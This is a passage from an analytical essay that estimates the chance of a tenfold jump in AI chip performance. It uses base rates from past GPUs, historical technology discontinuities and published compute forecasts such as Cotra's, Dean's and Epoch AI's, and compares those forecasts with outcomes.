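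That calculation treats compute and algorithmic progress as independent, and they probably are not. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the length of tasks that AI agents can complete depends on compute and algorithms. In this model, investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test ideas. If that is right, a large hardware step would also speed up algorithmic progress after a delay, and eight months would be too low.

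In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Studies that rely on such estimates may credit compute with gains that came from algorithms. A commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Kaplan says only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

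A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with a leading laboratory's total capacity. At 40% utilization, 1.7 million H100s would finish it in less than two days. If other frontier runs are of similar size, a laboratory that received a tenfold better chip would not need the chip to train one more model of the same kind. It could run more experiments, serve more users or train a much larger model, and the effect on capabilities would depend on which it chose.

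## Base rates and forecasts

Nvidia's data-center GPUs took seven steps from the K20X in 2012 to Rubin in 2026, and none of them was tenfold like for like. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple way to turn such a record into a probability for the next step:

probability = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no successes in seven trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/9, or 11%. Seven trials are few, so the true rate could be much higher. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which seven misses in a row would have only a 5% chance:

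(1 − p)⁷ = 0.05, which gives p = 35%

The 11% is probably too high. Laplace's rule starts by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance that the first new chip is ten times better. Applied before each of the seven steps, it would have given 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, down to 12.5%. Those probabilities add up to 1.7 expected tenfold jumps, and there were none. The rule also ignores the size of the steps, so it gives the same 11% for a hundredfold gain, because no step reached that either.

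An estimate based on the sizes of past steps is much lower. With number format and sparsity held equal, the seven steps have a geometric mean of about 2.4x, and the largest is the V100's 5.9x. If the logarithms of the steps follow a bell curve, the chance that the next one reaches tenfold is between 1% and 2%, after allowing for the small sample. That may be too low, because the V100's step came from a new kind of circuit, and a curve fitted mostly to ordinary steps predicts such steps poorly. A forecaster who weighs both methods might estimate a 3% to 5% chance of a tenfold step in the next generation, or roughly 9% to 14% for at least one in the next three generations.

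### How the reference class changes the answer

The estimate also depends on which chips count as comparable.

| Reference class | Trials | Tenfold gains | Laplace's rule | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-center GPUs, like for like | 7 | 0 | 11% | 35% |
| The same GPUs by best advertised peak | 7 | 1 | 22% | 52% |
| Like-for-like steps of five makers | 12 | 0 | 7% | 22% |
| First chips of a new kind, like for like | 3 | 0 | 20% | 63% |
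| The same three, by gains users reported | 3 | 2 | 60% | 98% |
| Start-up chips, total output | 6 | 0 | 13% | 39% |
| Start-up chips, per-user speed | 7 | 1 | 22% | 52% |

The one success in the second row is the step from the V100 to the A100, which looks tenfold only because the format changed and the newer figure assumes sparsity. The third row adds one step each from AMD, Amazon and Intel and two from Google. These companies mostly rely on the same manufacturing advances as Nvidia, so the five extra steps provide less evidence than five independent trials would.

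The three new kinds of chip are the GPU as a replacement for the CPU, Google's first TPU and the V100 with its tensor cores. None counts as a tenfold jump when the old and new chips both run well-tuned software in the same number format. But users of the first two reported gains of more than tenfold, and counting those as successes raises the estimate from 20% to 60%. With only three cases, this class mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of a jump.

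The six start-up chips are those of Graphcore, Mythic, Lightmatter, Cerebras and Groq, plus Etched's Sohu, which never reached customers in its announced form. The last row adds Taalas because its chip delivers text to one user more than ten times as fast as a GPU can. Napier and Euclyd's system are left out because neither has shipped. The companies counted are well known, and a full list of failed AI chips would be longer and lower the rate.

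A tenfold gain can be unlikely for any one chip but much more likely across many. If twenty start-ups each had an independent 2% chance of a tenfold gain, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 33%. Most of the designs face the same limits on memory and data movement, so their chances are not independent and the combined figure should be lower.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for a broader base rate in the history of technology. It collected 37 trends (38 by the count in its statistics), partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Grace, who led the work, then judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend (Grace 2020).

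Ten events were both robust and worth more than a century of earlier progress. The sizes below are AI Impacts' estimates.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 100 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
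| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

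About a third of the trends had at least one jump worth a century or more of progress, but such jumps occurred only about once per trend per thousand years. This rate can't be applied to chips because their performance, doubling every 2.3 years, grows about 10¹³-fold in a century, so even a thousandfold jump would be too small to count.

The trends nearest to AI hardware were smooth. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, in telecommunications performance, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. The AlexNet evidence is weak because there were only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

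Jumps were much more common in measures of product features than in measures closer to overall performance. The 16 trends for product features, such as ship size, each averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3 such jumps, and none amounted to a century of progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, multiplied the energy per unit of weight by thousands, but Grace found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The start-up chips fit this pattern, since per-user speed is closer to a product feature and total output per dollar is closer to overall performance.

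A forecaster could also have foreseen the cause of some of the ten events. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to do so in 1919. The record speed then jumped to about four times that of the best liner, because it reflected all the earlier gains at once. Similarly, graphics hardware had improved for years before CUDA made those gains available to neural networks.

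AI Impacts warns that its researchers chose trends they suspected of containing jumps, so the results are at best a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur elsewhere. Four of the ten events also come from three overlapping measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the events are less varied than the number of trends suggests. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. If the size of ships was already growing faster than exponentially, as Grace thinks the naval data suggest, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend rather than 400.

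### The case against a single trend line

Anyone who uses a base rate from past GPUs assumes that the next important chip will resemble them. That was safe to assume while nearly all AI ran on GPUs and similar chips, but designers now keep a model's weights in separate memory chips, in SRAM on the die, or in the wiring itself. Each approach has a different bottleneck. A forecast of high-bandwidth memory doesn't apply to a Groq chip, which has none, and a forecast of peak FLOP/s doesn't include any gain from using the same circuits better.

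The alternative is to forecast each architecture separately. A forecaster would list an architecture's limits in design, manufacturing and deployment, then estimate how much more useful work it could do if engineers removed one of them. The main limit of SRAM chips, for example, is memory capacity.

This is a good reason to distrust narrow error bars but a weaker reason to expect a tenfold jump, because several architectures with separate limits could all stay behind the GPU. A large jump is most likely where a rival already does much more arithmetic per dollar or per watt and a single obstacle keeps developers from using it, as limited range once held back airplanes. Taalas comes closest to meeting these conditions, according to its own unconfirmed cost figures. The photonic and memristor chips do not meet them, because converting between analog and digital signals already cancels most of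 their advantage.

### Super-exponential growth

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) makes a more ambitious argument for large gains. It starts from a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which plots the calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy from 1900 onward. The post adds a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, and fits a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, reaching 0.93 years by 2023. Extending the curve to 2030 gives about 1,000 times as much compute per dollar, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential.

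The proposed mechanism is a succession of technologies, from mechanical relays to integrated circuits. Each improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, until another overtakes it. Studies of GPUs alone cover a single technology and so find a longer doubling time. The post names no successor to the GPU, but argues that forecasters who assumed a constant growth rate would have been wrong throughout the previous century.

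Commenters objected that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that each operation requires a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that the curve tracks price, which can fall even if chips stop improving. Nvidia's profit margins leave room for price cuts. But another commenter, a former chip designer, pointed out that AMD, which makes the card on the chart, had little room to cut prices, since it made only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023.

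The same commenter's other, more damaging objection is that growth slowed over the period when it should have sped up according to the curve. By his reading of published prices, a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003, and eleven years from 2012, which means doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years.

Results since 2023 also favor the ordinary exponential. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second (operations times bit width) in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, a gain of 2.5x. At a steady rate, tenfold growth over seven years would give 2.5x by then, while thousandfold growth would give about 15x. Kurzweil's chart tracks the best value on the market rather than the average purchase, but the gain by that measure is also small. The RX 7600 offered about 2.5 × 10¹² bit-operations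 per second per dollar in 2023, and the best AI chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers 3.6 × 10¹². A new technology could still arrive before 2030, but it would now have to supply most of the thousandfold gain by itself.

### Ten times or a hundred from a custom chip

Two participants in the online discussion *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?* disagreed about how much custom hardware could add. They wrote before GPT-3's API opened to the public. Steve Byrnes proposed that forecasters ask how dependent advanced AI would be on unusual hardware. His examples ranged from a 10% gain from a custom chip to a trillionfold speedup from a quantum computer. He reasoned that if the hardware were rare, governments might be able to control who ran the AI, at least for a couple of years.

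Another participant replied that a gain of more than 100x would be a surprise, and offered to bet that it would be less than 10x compared with the hardware of other major AI companies. Byrnes had no firm view, but thought exotic hardware could plausibly cut energy use by orders of magnitude. He put the chance of an overwhelming quantum speedup below 5%. He would be less surprised by a 100x gain from replacing GPUs or TPUs with a custom chip than by another 100x from replacing that chip with photonic, brain-like or quantum hardware, because the brain does far more in parallel than a GPU and a custom chip might capture much of that difference.

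The comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks because a chip's higher speed compensates for its lower parallelism. At the super-exponential post's estimate of 1,000 synapses per neuron, the brain has roughly 86 trillion synapses. If each is active ten times a second, as one commenter on the post suggested, the total is about 9 × 10¹⁴ events per second, close to an H100's peak rate for 16-bit operations. More parallel circuits would help only if the chip could also power them and supply them with data.

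The first TPU's lead of roughly 30x was over a CPU, not a GPU. Multiplying it by the gain of up to 10x from CPUs to GPUs to reach 100x therefore counts part of the gain twice.

So far, a forecast of a gain of less than 10x would have been right for training and for total inference output. It would have been wrong for per-user speed on a small model if Taalas's chip counts, though no major AI company has reported depending on that chip.

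Lennart Heim set out the conditions for a larger gain in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts from 2021. He argued that no single model explains hardware progress, because transistors, chip architectures and computing technologies all contribute. Applications with enough demand move from general-purpose to specialized chips and improve quickly, while the rest stay on slower hardware. Bitcoin mining had moved entirely to specialized chips. AI hardware remained less specialized because researchers kept changing their models, but Heim expected orders of magnitude of progress if they settled on one model architecture and chip makers built for it.

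Developers have since largely settled on the transformer, but even Etched gave up its transformer-only design. Heim's condition has been met more fully only where a chip is built for one finished model.

### Forecasts with dates

Heim also described the hardware estimates in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. She also sketched how a 144-fold gain might come about in roughly 20 years:

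3 (better transistors) × 6 (chips designed for deep learning) × 2 × 2 × 2 (lower costs) = 144

The three doublings come from spreading research costs over more years, spreading the purchase price over a longer working life, and making chips in larger production runs. All three assume that chips improve more slowly, so buyers replace them less often. So far, the opposite has happened. At the 1.7-year doubling time Epoch AI found, a 144-fold gain would take about 12 years. Cotra called these estimates unusually unstable, and her doubling time of 2.5 years lies outside Epoch AI's 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

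The most detailed forecast to check is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which supports AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI development. Dean projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He attributed 1.35x a year to more efficient chips and 1.65x to making more of them, with production limited by packaging and memory. The scenario has AI systems outperforming human researchers in 2027 but includes no hardware jump. Dean expected automated chip design to raise the average chip's performance per unit of area in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mostly through chips specialized for inference.

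| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | Every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Super-exponential curve, 2023 | Doubles every 0.93 years, then faster | Every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Dean, 2025 | Rubin has 6 times the H100's FP16 peak | 4 times |
| Dean, 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents by end of 2025 | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |

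Dean's forecast for Rubin was too high for FP16 performance but too low for total compute, which he measured as operations times bit width. By that measure, Rubin reaches 8.9 times the H100's total. Dean had expected Nvidia to keep its usual balance between number formats, but the company favored the shorter ones.

Dean's total for 2025 was close to the outcome in the table, which is Epoch AI's estimate and assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The units differ slightly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips by their 8-bit peak. Using Dean's unit would count the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic and add about 2 million to the number sold. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, similarly found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across all the scenario's quantitative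 predictions, it found that progress was about 65% as fast as forecast.

These results show that a forecast without a jump worked well for the supply of compute in 2025. They are weak evidence about jumps, since a year without a tenfold step would be likely even if such steps happened in a third of generations. The published forecasts are also not independent, because Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's projections, and Dean took his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI.

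*Slowdown After 2028* derives a similar rate from the cost of whole training systems. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip, with each chip providing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A GB200 system costs about $55,000 per chip, and each chip has 2.5 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore improved 1.42x a year over two years. Compute for the largest training systems has grown about 3.55x a year because developers also spend more. If that trend continued, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If spending levels off before then, growth falls to the 1.4x a year that better hardware provides, and a one-step jump would matter far more to forecasts than it does now.

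### Room for improvement and the size of a step

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six if it approached Landauer's limit. The lower figure is close to the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated for the best conventional FP16 chip. Both figures describe the total improvement still possible, over any length of time. At 2.4x per generation, a hundredfold gain would take about five generations and a millionfold gain about sixteen.

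Forethought expects faster progress because AI could take over the research. Historically, each doubling of all research inputs to computer hardware brought about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. Forethought expects a lower return as chips approach physical limits and when AI automates only the thinking, but gives a 65% chance that AI work on chip technology would be enough to make progress accelerate. AI has begun to do some of this work. Bill Dally said in 2026 that moving Nvidia's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU.

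Factories would still slow the process. Forethought expects that adding new technology to existing production lines would take months, and that making a useful number of chips would take many more. Automated design would therefore most likely shorten the wait between generations rather than make each step larger. If a new generation arrived every six months, four ordinary steps of 2.4x would multiply performance about 33-fold in two years, without any single step reaching tenfold.
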